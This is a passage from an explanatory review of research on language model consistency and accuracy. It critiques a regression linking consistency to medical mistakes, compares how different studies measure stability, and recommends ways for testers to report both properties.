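There are several reasons to treat this as a lead to follow up. The first is that the sample is small. The analysis has 440 combinations of model and concept, but the effect comes from differences between models, and only nine models were available because one had been discontinued. When Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed for this in the standard error, the p-value rose from below 0.000001 to 0.036. Even that is probably too low, because this kind of correction tends to understate uncertainty when there are so few groups. When they compared concepts within each model,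 the coefficient fell to 0.147 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The result also depends on one of the 12 tests. Without it, the coefficient fell to 0.617, with a p-value of 0.236. In this test, the model has to give a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and later recognise that the reasoning is incomplete. A capable model might fail because it explains the answer too well and then accurately judges the explanation to be sufficient. It would count as inconsistent because it ignored the instruction to give incomplete reasoning. If capable models also make fewer medical mistakes, this test alone could produce the observed relationship.

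Differences in ability are hard to rule out as an explanation because the control for medical knowledge is weak. Accuracy on the exam questions averaged 90%, which leaves little room for strong models to score higher than the others. The models differed much more in how often they avoided the medical mistakes, with GPT-5.2 avoiding 53% and the much older GPT-4o only 15%. GPT-4o was also close to perfect on several consistency tests, so a model like it can make consistency correlate with mistakes even if consistency doesn't cause any.

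The way the mistakes were selected also affects how the models compare. In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) collected mistakes from simulated consultations, turned each into a short scenario, and kept it only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake. If neither did, the procedure could make the scenario harder and try again. Physicians then confirmed 211 of the mistakes. Both models are among the nine in the regression, and this selection makes them look worse relative to the other seven than a random set of medical questions would.

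Mancoridis and Hitzig describe their analysis as observational. Their finding refutes the assumption that a more consistent model must be safer, but it isn't good evidence that making a given model more consistent would make it more dangerous.

By contrast, an older comparison between models found that the most accurate one, Claude 1.2, was also the most coherent. That paper, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), tested whether models accept what follows from the claims they accept.

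### Comparing answers or comparing models

Most of the apparent conflict disappears when the studies are sorted by what varied and what they compared.

| Study | What varied | Compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Nothing but chance | Answers | More agreement, somewhat more often right |
| Ding | Nothing but chance | Models | More agreement, no more accurate |
| *Is This Your Final Answer?* | An irrelevant sentence | Answers | More stable, more often right |
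| Xu and colleagues | Misleading context | Correct answers | More related knowledge, more robust |
| *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* | Writing or judging | Models | More consistent, more mistakes |
| *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* | Writing or judging | Concepts within a model | No clear relationship |

A model's stable answers are usually more accurate than its unstable ones, because a model that knows an answer tends to repeat it. This link is weaker when the questions touch on more misconceptions. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70% of an easy set of questions, has a firm misconception about 5% and guesses on the rest. Its stable answers are right 93% of the time (70/75). On a hard set where it knows 30% and has a firm misconception about another 30%, its stable answers are right only half the time, which is still better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.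 These figures are invented, but the contrast resembles the one between the arithmetic questions in the C3 study and GPT-4.1's results on GPQA.

Models being compared also differ in how readily they settle on one answer. Training can turn guesses into firm answers without adding knowledge, which raises consistency but leaves accuracy unchanged. Ding suggests that training after the initial text-prediction stage may have done this to GPT-4.1, but did not test it.

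Ding simulated a system that starts with a cheaper model and passes questions with low agreement to a more expensive one, ending with GPT-4.1. At best, the system answered 36% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4.1 mini alone answered 40% correctly. Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping once a consensus had formed reduced the number of samples by 60% on average without increasing the error rate.

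The errors the researchers could detect depended on what they varied. Repeating a question reveals guesses, and adding an irrelevant sentence also reveals answers that depend on the exact prompt. Neither method reveals a misconception that the model repeats consistently. To find one without an answer key, the tester needs a logical link between the misconception and something the model gets right. For example, a model that says Sydney is Australia's capital may also say that the parliament sits in Canberra and that a capital is normally where parliament sits, which conflicts with its first answer.

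### Questions with no wrong option

A model that answers every question on a test correctly will look consistent, even if it has no particular tendency to stick to what it has said. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the effect of accuracy by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so a model can't look consistent just by picking the right one each time. They checked whether the model's belief stayed the same as the text it was reasoning about grew longer.

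Tsujimura and colleagues found that size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved belief consistency but also increased logical failures. They conclude that consistency of belief and superficial consistency are not necessarily directly linked.

This design separates consistency from knowledge, but its scores can't replace a test on factual claims. When every option is correct, a model that switches from one to another hasn't necessarily produced a false statement, so the proof that a violation contains an error no longer applies. The switch counts as a failure only because the model had already committed to an option. A model may also keep to an arbitrary choice more or less firmly than to a fact it has learned. The design is still good for finding out what makes models keep to a position. Its scores also depend on how well a model follows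 the growing text, which is presumably why Tsujimura and colleagues count reasoning failures separately.

### Reporting both properties

For negation pairs with an answer key, the tester should publish the three counts from the first table (both right, one right, and both wrong) and the number of pairs the model declined to answer. Readers can calculate everything else from these.

| | Model A | Model B |
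|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Consistency | 92% | 68% |
| Consistent pairs that are right | 87% | 100% |
| Errors in contradictory pairs | 25% | 100% |

The last row is the most useful for anyone who plans to use consistency checks to detect errors, because it gives the share of errors that those checks would flag. Readers could calculate this share for negation pairs from accuracy and consistency, but few will do so.

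The third row has to be measured for each model, since a consistent answer from one model can be much less likely to be correct than one from another. Pinhanez and colleagues found that at low temperatures, models with higher overall accuracy were also more accurate on the questions they answered consistently.

For repeated answers or groups of paraphrases, the tester can plot each question's accuracy against its stability. *Is This Your Final Answer?* calls the four regions of this plot mastered (accurate and stable), brittle (accurate but unstable), biased (inaccurate but stable) and unlearned (inaccurate and unstable). It draws the boundaries at the median of all the questions, so adding easy questions can turn a mastered question into a brittle one. Fixed boundaries, such as 80% on both axes, avoid this and allow comparisons between tests.

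A tester who doesn't have a full answer key should have experts label a random sample of the consistent pairs, because counting violations doesn't reveal errors in those pairs. If 87 of 100 sampled pairs are right, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on all consistent pairs is about 79% to 92%. The tester can estimate accuracy on contradictory negation pairs without labels, because exactly one answer in each pair is right.
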